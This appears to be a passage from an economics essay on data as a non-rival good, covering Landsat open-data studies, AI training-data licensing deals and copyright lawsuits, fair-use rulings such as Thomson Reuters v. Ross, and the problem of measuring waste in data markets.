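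The result supports Hotelling's case for marginal-cost pricing. Coase's objection still applies, though, because free downloads don't show whether users value the images at more than the satellites cost. Landsat is also weak evidence about the effects of forcing private firms to share their data, since NASA did not depend on sales.

Several studies have looked for effects beyond the number of downloads. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) examined gold exploration. Landsat satellites mapped some regions earlier than others and clouds spoiled some images, so exploration companies got useful images of different regions at different times, for reasons unrelated to gold. After Landsat mapped a region, the rate of significant gold discoveries there nearly doubled, and the market share of new entrants rose from about 10% to 25%.

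These results measure the effect of having the images, not the effect of making them free. They are still relevant to Jones and Tonetti's argument that firms hoard data to protect themselves from newcomers, because newcomers did better relative to established firms when the government supplied the data to everyone.

Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, find that easier access to Landsat images led to a large increase in the quantity and quality of research, and particularly helped scientists with fewer resources. A charge for data would probably exclude such scientists, like the university in the purchase-records example.

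### Who pays for AI training data?

AI developers train their models on text from many publishers and websites, so this market has several buyers and sellers. Some developers pay for the text, some copy it without paying, and many do both.

*Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists deals and lawsuits between AI companies and news publishers up to early November 2026. Meta agreed to pay News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year to use its content in AI products. OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the Times of India could be worth around $5 million a year, and its deal with the Indian Express Group about $3 million. Google recently signed deals with CNN and the British publisher Reach, and Microsoft signed one with Nine Entertainment in Australia.

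Publishers take advantage of non-rivalry by selling the same articles to more than one buyer. News Corp has deals with OpenAI and Meta, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha has agreements with OpenAI and Google. Each buyer negotiates separately, which in principle allows the individual prices that Lindahl proposed, but the prices also reflect bargaining power and legal risk. Folha signed with OpenAI to settle a lawsuit, so part of what OpenAI gave may have been for ending the case rather than for the articles.

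Many publishers are suing AI companies. More than 30 US local newspaper publishers, with 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying their work without permission. Canadian publishers are suing Anthropic. CNN, which has a deal with Google, is suing Perplexity, an AI search company.

One would expect this pattern if some buyers free-ride on content that others help fund. If Meta's payments help pay for journalists at the Wall Street Journal, a developer that copies the articles without paying benefits from those journalists too. But the lawsuits are allegations, and they don't show how much of their training data developers took without paying. They include only publishers who objected and could afford to sue, so they leave out small websites that never found out about the copying.

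Two of the disputes concern intermediaries and resemble the resale problem that Ali and colleagues analyse. News Corp accuses the browser maker Brave of scraping its content and selling it to AI companies. Reddit accuses Perplexity of using outside firms to get around its access controls, and a judge found the claim plausible enough to let the case continue. If the accusations are right, a developer that refuses a publisher's price can buy the same text from someone else, which limits what the publisher can charge.

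Schemes that charge crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, depend on the same barriers. A website can collect a fee only if it can recognise crawlers and block those whose owners don't pay. A crawler that passes for an ordinary reader, or a reseller that has already copied the page, escapes the charge. A uniform fee per page would also bring back the single-price problem.

### What have the courts decided?

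Text on the web is less excludable if the law lets developers copy it without permission. In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts have so far reached different conclusions.

In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the startup Ross Intelligence in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross wanted to build a legal search tool and asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on its legal database, Westlaw. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Thomson Reuters refused, so Ross bought questions and answers that a third party had derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of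 the legal points in a judgment.

Thomson Reuters had a clear reason to refuse, since Ross was building a competing product. Jones and Tonetti describe this kind of hoarding. The ruling protects publishers' incentive to pay for work such as the headnotes, but it may deprive lawyers of another search tool.

The trial court in the same case had relied heavily on lost sales of data. It found that Ross had harmed Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025). This argument is partly circular, because developers have to buy licences only if the law forbids unpaid training, so the size of the market depends on how the court rules.

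How far the decision extends to chatbots is contested. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of a group of rights holders that the reasoning also threatens chatbot makers. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. On that view, the ruling makes something excludable that should stay free for all to use.

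The lawsuit against Anthropic over books ended differently. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers have filed claims for about 91% of them. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly obtained millions of books from pirate websites.

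Under that ruling, a developer has to pay for a copy of a book but not for training on it. At an assumed price of $20 per book, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each of the 482,000 books for about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement. The settlement is therefore a poor guide to what developers will pay in future. A developer that buys its books legally would pay each author about as much as a single reader does, however valuable the book is for training. This encourages the use of existing books but does little to fund new ones.

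The flat payment doesn't reflect value either. A reference work that improves many of a chatbot's answers earns the same $3,000 as a novel that hardly affects them.

### Lost readers and lost data

AI can also affect the production of data by replacing the websites it learned from. People who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit the page it came from. How much a fall in visits reduces production, if at all, depends on who produces the data and why.

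A newspaper pays for reporting with revenue from subscriptions and advertising, which depends on having readers. If it loses readers, it may have to cut reporters, though licence fees could replace some of the lost revenue. Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, so fewer visits don't directly reduce its ability to produce them. Over time, though, fewer visits could leave it with fewer volunteers, because new volunteers usually start out as readers.

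On a site such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, some users produce data by asking. Suppose 1,000 programmers have the same problem. One posts a question, another answers it, and the other 999 read the answer. If a chatbot helps the 999 instead, the site loses visits but the public record is unchanged. If it helps the one who would have posted, nobody writes the public answer. The chatbot's maker may still have the conversation, but other developers can't use it as they could have used a public post.

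To tell these effects apart, researchers need to count new questions, answers and edits separately from page views. Even a fall in new questions could be harmless if most of the missing ones were duplicates. Later users need the site to keep getting answers to problems that nobody has solved before.

### How large is the total waste?

Experimenters can measure waste directly in the laboratory games because they set the costs and benefits. Measuring it in a real market would require knowing what the data costs to produce, how payment affects production, and what the data is worth to every user, including those who don't buy it.

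Landsat's sales and download figures give a rough estimate of the loss from excluding users. Sales of about $5 million for 25,000 scenes imply an average price of about $200. Suppose that removing the charge caused all of the 975,000 extra downloads in 2009. Nobody had been willing to pay $200 for those scenes, so they were worth at most $195 million a year to users, or about $98 million if their values were spread evenly between zero and $200. That estimate is probably too high, because other changes also encouraged downloads. But even if removing the charge caused only a tenth of the increase, the charge had prevented use worth nearly $10 million a year while raising $5 million.

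The official valuations are far higher. USGS cites a 2017 study that put the annual benefits of Landsat data at $2.06 billion in the United States and $3.45 billion worldwide. USGS's *Economic Valuation of Landsat and Landsat Next 2023* (2024) values the images that people accessed in 2023 at $25.63 billion. These figures cover the whole value of the images, rather than only the part that would be lost if users were charged. The 2023 figure also includes indirect users, whereas the calculation above counts only what the people downloading the images would pay. For example, a scientist with a small budget might be unable to pay $200 for an image that helps thousands of farmers.

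USGS's *Economic Valuation of Landsat Imagery* considers what would happen if the agency charged fees again. But even a perfect estimate of the loss from those fees would not measure free-riding among those who pay for data, because the government is Landsat's only funder.

None of these studies estimates the total loss in a market with several independent buyers and sellers. For AI training data, published deals include some prices, but not the most each developer would have paid. Lawsuits reveal some unpaid copying, but not the products nobody built because a publisher refused a licence, or the articles nobody wrote because copying made them unprofitable. Listings on data marketplaces such as Datarade rarely include prices.

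Researchers can't use the models to estimate waste in real markets without better data. In the examples of several buyers paying the same sources, the waste ranged from negligible to severe. To place a real market in that range, researchers would need to know how many buyers share each source, how they check its data, and what each buyer gains from greater accuracy. Firms usually keep all of this confidential.
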